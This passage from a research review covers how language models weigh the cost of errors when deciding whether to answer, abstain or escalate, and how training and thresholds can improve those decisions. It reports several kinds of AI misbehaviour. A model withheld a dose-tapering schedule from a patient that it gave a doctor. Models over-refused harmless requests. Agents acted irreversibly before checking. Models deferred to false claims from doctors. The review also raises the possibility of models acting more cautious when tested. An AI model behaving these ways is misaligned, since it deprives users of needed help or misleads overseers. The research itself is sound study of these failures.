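| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Barely moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction, but not far enough |

The Claude models' adjustments fell furthest short at the extremes. The models may have been reluctant to treat a missed emergency as a tenth as serious as an unnecessary visit, since that is a strange instruction for a medical adviser. But that would not explain why they also fell short when the prompt made a missed emergency 100 times as serious, since following that instruction only meant being more careful. People in detection experiments show a similar pattern, adjusting their decisions less than they should.

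In another version, the prompt gave the threshold itself, such as 9%, so the model didn't have to work it out from the costs. The results were similar. Configurations without reasoning still kept to a narrow range of low thresholds and referred too many patients when the prompt set a high one. Trouble converting costs into a threshold therefore can't be the main reason they failed to adjust.

As on exam questions, a model can apply the stated costs correctly and still make a bad decision because its probability estimate is wrong. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

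### Other decisions with unequal costs

Stated costs have also affected decisions outside triage, though less reliably. In the diagnosis study, models could declare a patient ill or well, or defer the decision. Stating the three costs usually moved the recovered ratios in the right direction, though some stopped short and some overshot. Ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

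DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when a model should act on its own prediction and when it should pass the case to a person. The tasks included predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking and whether a lender would approve a loan. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for similar cases, so the model had an estimate to work with. If acting on a wrong prediction costs four times as much as escalating, the model should act when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often two models made the better choice:

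| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Costs stated and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs and the reasoning, while either one helped GPT-5-mini. But this comparison used only one cost ratio, and both models started with implicit thresholds of about 55%, so anything that made them more cautious would have improved their scores. The triage study is stronger evidence because it varied the ratio in both directions.

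Small models can fail at such decisions even when every cost is in the prompt. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters choices such as whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Step-by-step reasoning cut this share to between 5% and 8% for three of the more capable models. Mentioning payoffs also changed the stated probabilities, even though the evidence was the same. This is a good reason to ask for probabilities separately, as the triage study did.

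Some tests vary the penalties for errors only when scoring. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, gives every model the same prompt and then scores the decisions under three sets of penalties. In one set, the penalty for a missed emergency is 50. In another, the penalty for an unnecessary referral is 8 because the hospitals are nearly full. This can show which model's default decisions suit which clinic, but not whether a model would adapt if told that the hospitals were full.

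### Why exam questions gave a different result

RiskEval tells models the penalty for wrong answers to exam questions. Raising that penalty from 0.1 to 100 points barely changed how often they abstained. In the triage study, models' decisions shifted substantially when the stated costs varied over a similarly wide range. The studies differ in several ways that might explain the different results, and the evidence rules out some of these explanations better than others.

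Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-5-mini. It kept answering most of the hardest exam questions at high penalties, but in triage, with reasoning, it followed the requested ratio closely. Capability seems to help, since GPT-5.4, unlike GPT-5-mini, could follow the ratio with minimal reasoning.

Reasoning made a clear difference in triage, where the same model with the same prompt responded to the stated costs when it reasoned and hardly at all when it didn't. But reasoning wasn't enough on the exam questions in RiskEval, where Wang and colleagues found that reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next also kept answering as the penalty rose.

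The diagnosis and escalation studies both let the model decline to decide, and stated costs still affected its choices. These results count against a simple version of the idea that models weigh costs properly when choosing between two real actions but not when one option is to say nothing. Without stated costs, some models in the diagnosis study deferred almost every case, so they did not generally avoid declining. But deferring or escalating a case, unlike leaving an exam question blank, passes it to someone who can deal with it. None of these studies compared the two on the same questions.

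Triage also differs from an exam in that the probability concerns the patient rather than the model's own answer. The escalation study shows that GPT-5-mini can take costs into account when its own prediction might be wrong, at least when the prompt supplies an estimate of accuracy. Moon also supplied the probability and found almost no response to the threshold, but the models were much smaller and had to choose without reasoning first. These results don't show whether a capable model would do as well if it had to estimate its own chance of being right.

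The wording of the instructions is a weaker explanation. The triage prompt told models to minimise expected cost, but when Mohamadi and colleagues gave a similar instruction with exam questions, the models almost never abstained.

A likelier explanation is that a triage decision doesn't require the model to withhold anything. "Yes" and "no" are both complete answers, and the costs help determine which is correct. In an exam, the model works out an answer and then has to withhold it because of a separate scoring rule. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that models judge a bet much better on its own than when it is attached to a question they could answer. It would also suggest that a model may answer the nurse when it should decline, because the question about grains is closer to an exam question than to triage.

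Researchers could test this with the triage cases. They could ask GPT-5-mini to name each patient's condition or abstain, with a stated penalty for a wrong diagnosis, and separately ask it whether to refer the same patient, with the same ratio of costs. If the model adjusted its referrals but not its abstentions, the difference would have to come from the kind of decision, since the model, reasoning level and patients would be the same.

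## Inferring stakes that nobody has stated

In the triage study, the prompt specified how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. The nurse asking about grains gives no such figure, so the assistant has to infer it. Yamin and colleagues found that models treated a missed emergency as the worse mistake even when the prompt left this figure out, but a fixed habit of caution about patients would produce the same result.

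A direct test would ask a model the same questions in settings that differ only in the consequences of an error, measure its confidence separately, and check whether its threshold for answering changes. No such experiment appears to have been published. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 provide indirect evidence by varying who was asking, what the answer was for, or what an action would do, while keeping the underlying question or task similar. Only two deliberately varied how serious the consequences were, and neither estimated a confidence threshold.

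### Cues to the stakes

An assistant has several cues about the stakes. The operator, the company that deploys the assistant, usually gives it standing instructions and might state there that it is a reference tool for hospital wards. Users may mention their job or reveal it by how they write. The subject matters because errors about doses usually do more harm than errors about football. An error also does more harm when the next step is hard to undo, such as an injection or a bank transfer, and less when someone will check the answer first.

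A later check can change whether the assistant should answer. Suppose a pharmacist reviews every dose and catches 97% of errors, and the nurse loses nothing when an error is caught. The nurse's expected loss from a wrong answer falls from 99 points to about 3, about the same as the programmer's penalty. The confidence needed to answer therefore falls from 99% to about 75%, so an assistant that is 80% sure should answer. Whether the nurse can get help elsewhere also matters, because it determines how much the nurse loses if the assistant declines.

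No single cue is reliable. A nurse may be writing a quiz, and a parent who mentions no job may be about to give a child the dose. The subject of the question about grains doesn't help an assistant judge the stakes, because the quiz team, the programmer and the nurse all ask the same thing.

### Whether models represent stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations contain information about stakes. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect text suggesting that an exchange could lead to significant harm. For training examples, they had GPT-4o invent high- and low-stakes situations and write messages that users might send in each. GPT-4o also rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases in the middle. They also removed examples in which a single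 word, such as "trivial", revealed whether the stakes were high or low.

They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to use software tools. The average AUROC was above 0.91. Llama-3.3-70B did somewhat better than the probes when the researchers prompted it to classify the text, so a model of this size can judge stakes fairly well when asked.

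In the earlier example, 5% of the people asking about grains were nurses, the rest were students, and the assistant was 80% sure of its answer. Under the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 could flag 89% of the nurses along with 25% of the students. Declining to answer only the people it flagged would score about 0.32 points per query, compared with 0.57 for recognising everyone correctly and 0 for declining everyone. At a stricter setting, which wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. In the example, those rates would score only 0.02 points per query, because the losses from the missed nurses would nearly cancel the gains from the students.

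These figures probably overstate the probe's performance. GPT-4o labeled the test data too, and the researchers again left out ambiguous cases. Their definition of high stakes is also broader than an assistant needs here. It covers a request for help with money laundering, where the danger doesn't come from a wrong answer.

The probe also reacted to individual words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Mild phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes led it to classify serious cases as low-stakes.

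*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) found a similar weakness in how 12 models handled harmful requests. They tended to react to risky wording instead of likely outcomes. Models that were harder to trick into harmful replies also refused more harmless requests. Reasoning versions did worse than ordinary ones, mainly because they refused more harmless requests with sensitive wording. These are safety refusals rather than abstentions, but a model could react to the word "dose" in the same way.

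### Same question, different asker

Several studies have changed who seems to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 22 pairs of clinical questions, with one version from a patient and the other from a doctor. In one pair, the patient takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam and has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus replied to each version five times. It gave the doctor a schedule for reducing the dose every time, but it always refused to give the patient one, although it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription.

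Gringras had each reply scored from 0 to 4 for harm caused by leaving out what the person needed. All five models that the study could compare did worse with patients. The average gap was 0.38 when scored by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36) when scored by an independent model, Gemini 3 Flash. In Gemini's scoring, the gap for Opus itself was only 0.06, so the alprazolam case is not typical of how Opus treated the two groups.

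Opus had the information it withheld from the patient, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The stakes might explain it, because a patient has nobody to check the schedule, which makes an error more dangerous. But a patient without a prescriber also has more to lose from not getting the information, and the model still withheld it. The paired prompts also differed in other ways, including tone, the kind of request and at least one clinical detail, so the result doesn't isolate any one cue.

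Models can also pick up on a user's role when the user doesn't state it. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) took 5,107 questions about recovering from opioid addiction and had a model rewrite each in the voice of a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner. Five models gave patients and caregivers about 19% less factual content than practitioners, and more emotional support. Compared with answers to a neutral version of the question, answers to patients and caregivers had at least 15% less factual content, while the amount for practitioners did not change. A distressed person may well be better off with a shorter, kinder reply, so this is evidence that models adapt to the asker, but not that they change their threshold for answering.

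In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 50 harmless medical questions, with either no introduction or a one-sentence one, such as "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this." The answers were about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, physician or researcher. On another 50 questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, claiming expertise did not reduce the number of safety warnings. The models seem to have responded more to the presence of an introduction than to what it said about the person.

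A user's role can also change how readily a model accepts their claims. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that in longer conversations the odds of a model going along with a false medical claim were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times for a medical student and 1.23 times for a nurse. Some deference to doctors makes sense because they are more often right, but a doctor who is about to act on a false belief needs correcting at least as much as a layperson does. A model that took the consequences into account should therefore not have become so much more agreeable.

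A job title affects the stakes, the user's likely knowledge, the chance that someone will catch an error, and the appropriate tone. Experiments that vary only who is asking can't separate these effects.

### Same question, different consequences

In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) gave 12 models low-stakes and high-stakes versions of dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. They varied the consequences but kept both versions on the same side of the relevant professional rule, so the right action stayed the same. For example, if a duty of confidentiality gives way only to serious harm, the harm was serious enough in both versions or in neither.

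The rate of appropriate actions still differed by an average of 10.3 percentage points between low and high stakes, with severe failures in some cases. Naming the profession, or making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker, had little effect. So models detect stakes from a description and act differently because of them, but in this experiment they should have acted the same. The dilemmas were also about what to do, not whether the model knew enough to answer.

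Models can also be less cautious when an answer is for practical use. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six scenarios in which the use of AI in organisations was correlated with an outcome, but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. Some prompts asked for academic scrutiny of the figures and others for practical advice. The models declined to infer a cause in 92% to 100% of the academic cases, but in 7% to 18% of the practical ones. When a practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a justification, one of 200 replies remained cautious.

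An unjustified conclusion does more harm when a company is about to act on it, so this looks like a shift in the wrong direction. But the practical prompts also set a different task, and a model may have left out a caveat because it wasn't asked for one. Telling the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored caution in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently recognise the problem, though that instruction also told them what kind of problem to look for.

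Actions that are hard to undo provide another test. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments to study 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The agent should carry out one version of the task in each pair. The other version contains a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask first. In the "high stakes" category, this change makes the possible consequences out of proportion to the request.

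When a model handled the ordinary version correctly, it held back on the high-stakes version about half the time, averaged across the 17 models. The rate ranged from 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 held back 74% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 51%. These comparisons are imprecise because each category has fewer than 40 pairs and each model tried each task once. They are still the best sign that some models can infer from a task alone when its consequences call for restraint. However, the agent had reason to stop because the consequences were large, not because it was unsure of an answer.

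Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, with tasks that only required a report. The refusal rates were almost identical, at 63.0% and 62.0%. Equal rates would be correct for agents that recognised every problem, because they would refuse every time in both groups. But these agents missed more than a third of the cases, so they had plenty of room to be more careful with the tasks that would change something.

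Some agents acted before checking. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it.

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, found a similar gap between noticing and acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pia, left out only details that the builder could infer from the previous step. With the other speaker, Lisa, inferring from the previous step gave the wrong answer for 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking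 a question.

Asking first guarantees about 5 points, while guessing earns 20*p* − 10 on average, where *p* is the builder's chance of being right. Guessing is therefore better only when the builder is more than 75% sure. It earns 10 points with Pia but loses an average of 3.3 with Lisa. The models' confidence ratings fell for Lisa's incomplete instructions, so they had learned that she was unreliable. Yet they didn't use this well when deciding whether to ask. Some asked both speakers too many questions, and others guessed too often. The prompt stated the scoring, and the models had to infer only their chance of being right. A model could likewise recognise the danger to a patient and still answer the nurse as it would answer anyone.

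### Tests and real use

A model that infers stakes well should behave differently in a test than in real use. A wrong answer to a medical benchmark question harms no patient, so a model that recognised the benchmark would be right to guess. Testing could therefore make a model look reckless even if it is careful with real patients. It could also make a model look more careful than it is, if the model has learned to show caution when someone is examining it.

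No published experiment seems to have presented the same questions as a test and as a real request to see whether models abstain at different rates. Models were more cautious with Okumura's academic prompts, which are more like an exam, than with the practical ones. But GPT-5-mini was more cautious with plain trivia than with exam questions. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a question looking like a test, because each also changed other things.

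### What developers ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to limit the harm from their own mistakes by expressing uncertainty, controlling the side effects of their actions, staying within the bounds of their task and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling effects on the real world. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises.

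These instructions only make sense if the model can tell which side effects matter, and none of them specifies how sure the model has to be. Judging by the refusal rates in AgentAbstain, OpenAI's models, like the others, don't yet seem to take much more care when an action will change something.

*Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes its minimum for emergencies, which is that Claude should always refer users to emergency services or "provide basic safety information" when a life is at risk, even if it can't go into more detail. Gringras reads Anthropic's position as putting helpfulness first when withholding information would cause harm. This guidance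 covers the harm that silence can do, which a simple rule of greater caution in medicine would miss.

### A test that would settle it

A direct test could use several hundred questions like the one about grains, with definite answers that the model gets right some of the time. The same nurse would ask each question in four messages:

1. The answer is for a quiz on the ward.
2. The answer is for a quiz on the ward, and the round is called "Fatal Overdoses".
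3. The nurse is "drawing this up now for bed six", and the pharmacy is open.
4. The nurse is drawing it up for bed six, the pharmacy is shut and the patient can't wait.

Using the earlier numbers, the thresholds should be 0% for both quiz messages, 99% when the pharmacy is open and 69% when it is shut. The topic, the difficulty and the asker are the same in all four messages. The second message uses alarming words although there is no danger, and the third and fourth describe real danger in ordinary words.

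The experimenters would first measure the model's confidence in a separate conversation that mentions none of this, for example by asking each question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Then, for each message, they would fit a curve to the decisions:

log-odds of abstaining = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × confidence

The model's threshold is then −*b*₀/*b*₁, the indifference point that Kumaran and colleagues estimated in much the same way. The slope *b*₁ also matters. If a model declines almost every prompt containing the word "overdose", its confidence will hardly affect its decisions and the slope will be close to zero.

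The possible explanations predict different thresholds:

| What the model does | Quiz | Quiz, alarming title | Syringe, pharmacy open | Syringe, pharmacy shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one level of caution | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Reacts to alarming words | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Reacts to danger in general | Low | Low | High | High or higher |
| Weighs errors against silence | Low | Low | Highest | In between |

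If the threshold doesn't move, the experimenters could ask the model in a separate conversation how serious an error would be in each case. A model that rates an error with the syringe as far more serious than one on the quiz can infer the stakes but doesn't use them when deciding whether to answer. The experimenters should also measure confidence again for each message, because mentioning a patient might make the model less sure of its answer. It could then abstain more often without requiring any more certainty than before.

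Another run would add the stakes, stated in points, to the same four messages. Several nurses and pharmacists could estimate these numbers beforehand. If the model adjusted only when it saw the numbers, it would be failing to infer the stakes. If it didn't adjust in either run, the problem would be in a later step, such as working out the threshold or acting on it. The experts would disagree about the exact numbers, so the order of the thresholds would be stronger evidence than their values.

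Each of the four messages should have many paraphrases, matched for length and urgency, because Moon and others found that the way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the penalty. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found similar effects from the conversation itself. When the evidence was neutral, a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss, while a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered it by 32 points in Gemma. The test also needs many questions. In the single-message part of *Why LLMs Give In*, the tendency to accept false claims varied far more between questions than between models, so the result from a handful of questions could depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

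The messages would also have to be believable, or the model might treat all four as an exam.

### When silence does more harm

An assistant should sometimes answer even when the stakes are high. Suppose a sailor two days from port writes that a crewmate has swallowed cleaning fluid, and asks whether to make him vomit. Nobody aboard can reach a doctor, and the assistant is 80% sure of the answer.

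Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one loses 99, as in the nurse's case, but silence loses 90 because the crew will probably do the wrong thing without advice. The threshold is then (99 − 90)/100, or 9%, so the assistant should answer. If the crew could reach a poisons specialist, the threshold would be back above 99%, as it is for the nurse when she can reach a pharmacist. A wrong answer is equally dangerous in both cases, so an assistant that simply became more careful whenever a life was at risk would refuse the sailor even when he has no other help.

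Even without a confident answer, the assistant can give the advice it is surest of, say which part is uncertain, and suggest how to keep trying to reach a doctor. For the crew, an answer with a one in five chance of being wrong is still better than only being told to seek medical attention.

Graders can easily miss the harm done by withholding help. In IatroBench, a detailed evaluation found such harm in 551 replies, but the primary judge gave 477 of them a score of zero for it. Two physicians who used the judge's scoring guide agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore blames the guide, which treats a refusal as at most a minor omission if it refers the user to help they can use. A developer who relied on such scores would conclude that refusing does almost no harm.

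### When users misstate the stakes

An assistant that infers stakes from what people say can be misled. A nurse who is tired of refusals might say that the question is for a quiz. Others might not mention a patient because they don't realize it matters.

A small number of such cases can change the right decision. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for students checking their homework and 99 for nurses, and some people who say they are students are really nurses. At 80% confidence, answering is better than declining only if the expected penalty is below 4. The assistant should therefore decline if more than about 3% of these "students" are nurses.

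If someone exaggerates the harm a wrong answer would do, the assistant may withhold an answer it should have given, and that person loses most by it. Claims that lower the threshold for answering are riskier. Examples are "it's only for a quiz", "a pharmacist will check it" and "there is no doctor here". The assistant can't simply ignore such claims, because the sailor's claim that no doctor is available is the reason it should answer.

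The assistant can look elsewhere in the conversation for evidence of what a question is for. An operator's statement that every user is a student on a revision site is harder for a user to fake than a remark in a message. If the user gives a precise body weight and asks what volume to inject, the assistant has good reason to doubt that the question is for a quiz. The assistant can also ask what the answer is for, but a user who has already been refused will know which reply gets an answer.

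## Training the decision or applying the threshold outside the model

Even when a prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, models seldom apply it well to their own answers. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to train the model under the penalty until it learns to withhold doubtful answers. The other is to let the model answer everything and have a separate program decide which answers to show.

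### Training with a penalty for errors

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. The model attempts each problem several times, the program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. This rewards guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do, because a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer.

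Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that frontier models almost never abstain on exam questions however large the stated penalty, propose a small change that they call Reinforced Hesitation. For each training problem:

1. The prompt tells the model that it may reply "I don't know".
2. The model writes eight replies.
3. A program gives each reply 1 point if it is correct, 0 if it is "I don't know", and −λ if it is wrong.
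4. Training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The penalty λ stays fixed throughout a training run, so each penalty produces a separate model. Answering gains points on average only when the probability of being correct is above the usual threshold, λ/(1 + λ). The model doesn't have to calculate this threshold or state its confidence, because training gradually discourages answers that lose points on average.

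The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 others:

| Penalty in training (λ) | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Score per question at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | −0.20 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 0.27 |
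| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 0.39 |

(The last column comes from a separate pass over the problems, so it differs slightly from what the other columns imply.)

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoided about five wrong answers per hundred problems and lost only one right answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 avoided another 2.5 wrong answers but lost 19 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 7.6 points.

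The models also tended to decline the harder problems. The model trained without a penalty got 88% of all the problems right, but only 34% of those that the penalty-1 model usually declined.

None of these models would be safe for the nurse, who needs answers to be right 99% of the time. The most cautious model is right 95.8% of the time when it answers. At a penalty of 99, it would lose about 2 points per question, so it would do better to decline every question.

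The training carried over to a new kind of medical question. A smaller model trained on short medical questions with a penalty of 5 answered only 7% of such questions, but it got 87% of those right, up from 50% without a penalty. On the longer case descriptions in MedQA, which it had not trained on, it answered 6% and got 86% of those right. Both accuracies are above the 83% that the penalty requires.

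A very large penalty can make training fail. On logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle, which earns 0 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20. But once a model declines every time, all eight replies get the same score, so training can't reinforce one over another.

### Why one model learns the average penalty

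Keeping a separate model for every penalty is impractical for a general assistant. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single model on the MATH problems, drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 each time and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with a range of 34 points across the five separate models.

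A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model ignores the stated penalty and gets a share *r* of problems right and a share *w* wrong. Its average score at a penalty of λ is *r* − λ*w*. The penalties are equally likely and have nothing to do with the problem, so its average over all of them is

*r* − [(0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5] × *w* = *r* − 3.6*w*

This is the score it would get from training with a fixed penalty of 3.6. Training therefore still teaches a model that ignores the prompt to answer when it is more than 3.6/4.6, or 78%, sure. The assistant that couldn't tell students from nurses had to use the expected penalty for the same reason. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model with the penalty fixed at 3.6, it did slightly better than the one that was told the penalty.

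Following the stated penalty would score higher still, so further training could in principle teach it, but the gain would be small. Based on the published scores, using the matching model for each of the five penalties averages 0.68 points per problem, while using the penalty-2 model for all five averages 0.65. People in the dots experiment had a similarly small incentive to move their criterion all the way.

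Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same trouble with thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each problem, they drew a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The refusal rate of their 4-billion-parameter model barely changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer. They attribute this to a noisy training signal. Averaging over thresholds could also explain the excess caution, because the penalty is 99 points at a threshold of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999, so a few extreme draws can dominate the average.

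### Training on examples of good decisions

Moon tried training the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on examples of the right decisions instead of rewarding it for making them. Moon first had the model answer 2,276 trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The training examples then paired each question with a threshold of 50% or 90%. The response in each example was the model's answer if its chance of being right was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

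After training, the model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold and almost none at 90%. It answered 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%, thresholds it had not seen in training. But at 30%, also unseen, it answered only 17%. A lower threshold should have produced more answers than at 50%, so the model had not learned what the threshold meant.

A variant trained at four thresholds (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) did better. It answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including between the trained values: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At thresholds it was not trained on, it scored above the always-abstain baseline at 40% and 60% but not at 75%.

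The variant trained on extra thresholds still failed the test that Moon had set in advance. The test compared the variant's decisions with those of a program that applies the threshold to an estimated probability. At an unseen threshold, the variant's decisions had to match the program's decisions for that threshold better than the program's decisions for a neighbouring trained threshold, and they never did. Moon trained only one copy of this variant, on 50% more examples, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds.

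Both versions were sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at the 75% threshold, each answered about 93% of questions, up from 1% and 5%. An engineer who asked a hospital assistant to be brief could unintentionally make it answer nearly all the questions it would otherwise decline.

The first version also seems to have learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it could answer itself, because a copy trained with estimates from another model chose equally well. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did benefit from estimates of its own accuracy. The same training at the 50% and 90% thresholds raised its score at the unseen 75% threshold from −0.054 to +0.088 points per question, though Moon ran this only once, on 500 questions.

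### Rewarding accurate confidence

After their attempt with stated thresholds failed, Wu, Liu and colleagues took the threshold out of the prompt. Their model gives an answer and states its confidence *p*, and a program releases the answer only if *p* is at least the threshold. The training reward is the average score this arrangement would earn over every possible threshold.

The calculation is easiest on the credit scale, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining *t*. Let *v* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At thresholds below *p*, the program releases the answer, which earns *v*. At thresholds above *p*, it withholds the answer and earns *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

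*pv* + (1 − *p*²)/2

If the answer's true chance of being right is *q*, then *v* averages *q*, and the score is highest when *p* equals *q*. Stating a figure 20 points too high or too low lowers the score by 0.02. The model therefore does best by stating the answer's true chance of being right, and it doesn't need to know anyone's threshold to do so.

Doubling this score and subtracting 1 gives *v* − (*p* − *v*)². *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed this reward under the name RLCR. It gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score.

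A model can't exploit this reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. Such an answer is perfectly calibrated but earns 0, while an answer with an honestly stated chance *q* of being right earns *q*² on average, so the model always gains from finding a better answer. Not every calibration reward has this property. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer at 50% confidence would average about −0.19, and a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score higher.

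Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often be uncertain. The table compares their method with ordinary training for correctness and with a separate model trained only to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right:

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other benchmarks |
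|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training plus a separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of question it trained on, with little loss of accuracy. On other benchmarks, the model was much better calibrated than after ordinary training, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still 21 percentage points. That is far too large for the programmer's 75% threshold, and even more so for the nurse's.

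Such training doesn't always work. When Moon used labelled examples to train OLMo 3 to output its estimated chance of being right, two of three attempts produced a model that gave 29% for almost every answer.

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained their small model on mathematics and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the program applied thresholds to its confidence. On a hard mathematics test, the ratio improved by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can therefore learn to judge its own answers well without being as accurate as a larger one.

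### Direct training against stated confidence

In theory, Reinforced Hesitation and RLCR should lead to the same decisions. If two models would give the same answers and one states its confidence accurately, releasing only the answers it gives with confidence above λ/(1 + λ) is the best that either can do.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the MATH problems. To test a threshold outside the model, they trained one model with RLCR and applied the right threshold for each penalty to its stated confidence. Reinforced Hesitation, which trains the model for the penalty, scored about the same as this method when there was no penalty. It led by 1.5 points per hundred problems at a penalty of 1, by about 4 at penalties of 2 and 5, and by 18.6 at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 10, it answered 62.9% of the problems correctly and 2.8% incorrectly, compared with 42.7% and 2.6%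 for the RLCR model.

Part of that last gap comes from a correctable error in the RLCR model's confidence. With a cut-off of 83% instead of 91%, the model would have given 38 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones per hundred problems. About 92% of the extra answers were right, so they were worth giving even at a penalty of 10. Correcting the confidence with labelled examples would have recovered about 6 of the 18.6 points. The rest is probably because the model trained for this exact penalty made better decisions.

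### Applying the threshold outside the model

The outside threshold needs no change to the model that answers. Wang and colleagues did a simple version of this in RiskEval by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. Moon's version has four steps:

1. Ask the model for its best answer and tell it never to abstain.
2. Measure P(True), the model's own probability that this answer is true.
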